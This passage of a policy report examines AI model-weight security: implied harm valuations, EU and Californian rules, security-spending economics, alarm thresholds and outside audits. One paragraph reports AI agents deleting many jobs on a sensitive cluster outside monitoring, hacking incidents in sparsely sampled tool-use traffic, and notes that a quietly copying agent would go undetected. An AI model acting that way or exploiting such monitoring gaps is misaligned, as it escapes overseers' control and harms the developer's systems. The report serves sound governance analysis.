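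The choice of level also implies a judgement about harm. Suppose moving from SL3 to SL4 would cost a developer an extra $1 billion a year and reduce expected thefts by states from 0.3 to 0.1 a year. If the developer decides the move is not worth the money, it is acting as if a theft does less than $1 billion / 0.2 = $5 billion of harm. If SL4 would prevent only 0.02 thefts a year, the figure is $50 billion. To defend its choice, the developer needs some idea of how much harm a theft would do and how many thefts SL4 would prevent, even if it has never written down either number.

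In standard risk management, organisations make these judgements earlier and more openly. According to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies and analyses particular risks.

Model capability is a reasonable trigger for security requirements, because it affects both how often attackers try and how much harm they could do. Capability triggers work less well when the threat changes after a model is released. If attackers acquire much better hacking tools, a model released a year ago needs stronger protection, but retesting its capabilities would give the same result. Anthropic partly allows for this by making the required level of security depend on the "strongest and most plausible threat actors", and deciding which actors are plausible requires another estimate of likelihood.

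### The EU Code and California's law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. They need to include states only if they expect states to attack. The Code exempts a model if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

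Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can give a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a probability range with a range of damage in euros. Even the numerical ranges can be very imprecise, since a 1–5% chance of €1–10 billion in damage implies an expected loss anywhere from €10 million to €500 million. Because the estimate concerns harm to the public, a developer can comply without publishing a separate probability of theft.

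The Code helps with the problem of hidden thefts by requiring signatories to make a first report to the authorities within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the weights. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act still binds Meta, which refused to sign the Code, and xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security.

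California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. The law does not set a minimum level of security or require an outside audit. Developers must report stolen or altered weights as a critical safety incident only if death or injury results, so an intelligence service could steal a model and use it secretly for years without triggering that duty.

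OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It covers risk tiers, deciding which risks to accept, and security. Laws of this kind mainly make developers write down their choices, which at least gives auditors something to check.

### How much to spend, and on what first

Gordon and Loeb (2002) proposed the best-known model of security spending in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm faces an attack with probability t, which succeeds with probability v and costs L. If the firm spends z, the success probability falls to S(v, z). The firm should choose the z that maximises

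net benefit = [v − S(v, z)] × t × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, that no amount of money makes an asset perfectly safe, that t and L stay fixed, and that the firm cares only about its average profit. For two families of S, they showed that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without spending. Willemson (2006) found functions that met the original assumptions but could justify spending 50%, so the 37% limit does not hold in general.

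The first invented example had 4 attempts a year, a 5% chance of success and a $2 billion loss, for an expected annual loss of $400 million. Suppose that spending $z million a year cuts the chance of success to 5% / (1 + z/100). The developer should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when

(1 + z/100)² = 4

z = 100

Spending $100 million halves the risk. The answer depends heavily on attempt frequency, though.

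| Attempts per year | Expected annual loss without new spending | Best annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $40 million | Nothing |
| 4 | $400 million | $100 million |
| 40 | $4 billion | $532 million |

An assessor who can't tell whether to expect 0.4 or 40 attempts a year can't use the model to set a budget. The best budget also depends on whose losses count. If the loss rises from $2 billion to $10 billion to include harm to others, the best spending at 4 attempts a year rises from $100 million to about $347 million.

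Deciding which safeguard to buy first is much easier. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether there will be 1 attempt a year or 10. Bandwidth limits cost $20 million a year and cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 3%. A rebuilt, isolated environment for the weights costs $60 million a year and cuts it from 5% to 2%. In either case, bandwidth limits prevent more successful attempts per dollar.

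| Attempts per year | Thefts prevented per $100 million, bandwidth limits | Thefts prevented per $100 million, isolated environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Bandwidth limits prevent twice as many thefts per dollar as the other safeguard in every row, because attempt frequency multiplies both columns equally. The ranking is more sensitive to how well each safeguard works. If bandwidth limits cut an attempt's chance of success only to 4%, the two safeguards would tie, so it is worth having a red team test the limits.

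The ranking shows which measures to buy first, but not when to stop. If the developer already has bandwidth limits, and the isolated environment would cut the remaining 3% chance of theft per attempt by the same proportion, to 1.2%, the environment prevents 0.018 thefts per attempt. At $2 billion a theft, that saves $36 million per attempt, so the environment pays for itself only if there are more than about 1.7 attempts a year. A developer that could have only one of the two measures would also need a rough estimate of the number of attempts a year, because above two, the isolated environment has the higher net benefit even though it prevents fewer thefts per dollar.

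### Thresholds that trigger a fixed action

A developer can also decide in advance what it will do when an indicator crosses a line. The line doesn't require an accurate probability, only confidence about which side of a break-even point the probability is on:

trigger probability = cost of the action / loss it would avoid if the danger is real

The alarm for unusual outbound traffic raised the probability of theft from 2% to 16%. Suppose that blocking all large transfers for a day costs $5 million and would stop half of real thefts, each of which would cause a $2 billion loss. Blocking is then worthwhile if the probability of theft is above $5 million / (0.5 × $2 billion) = 0.5%. If the starting probability were only 0.2%, the alarm would still raise it to 1.8%, so the developer should block the transfers in either case. Writing the rule down beforehand means staff don't have to debate it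 when the alarm goes off.

The same reasoning explains why a developer might act on a danger it has not confirmed. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming Astra model. By 18 August it was strengthening its monitoring and containment throughout training, citing this evidence and the Hugging Face incident in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If precautions cost $200 million and would avoid $10 billion of harm from a truly Critical model, they are worth taking at any probability above 2%. (Both figures are invented.)

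A trigger works only if someone is monitoring the indicator. Anthropic's monitors read 0.2% of the internal traffic in which models use tools, and rud.is reports that all the hacking incidents behind the higher misalignment rating occurred in that traffic. If the monitors sample exchanges at random, they have an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange from misconduct spread over 100. In another case, AI agents outside the monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic found out from the deletions, a sign that an agent quietly copying data would not have left.

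The other weakness is that a company can move the thresholds it sets. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated AI research in July. It explained both changes, and the automated research threshold did prove hard to define. But thezvi expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and argues that changing a rule because of a pending event should require much stronger reasons than it does now. For weight security, a developer could reduce this temptation by letting an outside body approve changes to its thresholds.

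### Outside audit

Auditors can check a developer's security claims without agreeing on the probability of theft. For example, they can test whether one person acting alone can copy the weights, or whether bandwidth limits apply in every data centre. Brundage and colleagues include theft of models among the four kinds of risk auditors should cover, and want auditors to examine the whole company because an audit of one system can miss a route to the weights through another. They recommend the lowest of their four levels of assurance for frontier AI in general, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that higher level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements.

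They also propose that audit findings expire automatically when their underlying assumptions stop being true, and that major releases or serious incidents lead to a new review. Estimates of the probability of theft could follow the same rule. If an auditor found that two people had to approve every copy of the weights, an assessor could assign insider attempts a low probability of success, but would have to withdraw that figure once the developer opened a data centre the auditor had not seen.

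Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A trust that oversees the company can request a review at other times, but according to thezvi it did not request one for the August report. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether those procedures work.

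METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, along with some material Anthropic had not published. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. The review did not concern weight security, but a reviewer with the unredacted appendix could assess the ten controls in the same way and say whether the six hidden caveats change the conclusion.

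Companies usually pay their own auditors, which threatens the independence that makes an audit trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial ties, a waiting period before staff move between auditor and developer, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want governments to settle whether insurance policies cover AI risks. An insurer that covered model theft would have its own reasons to check the audit and would have to price the risk.
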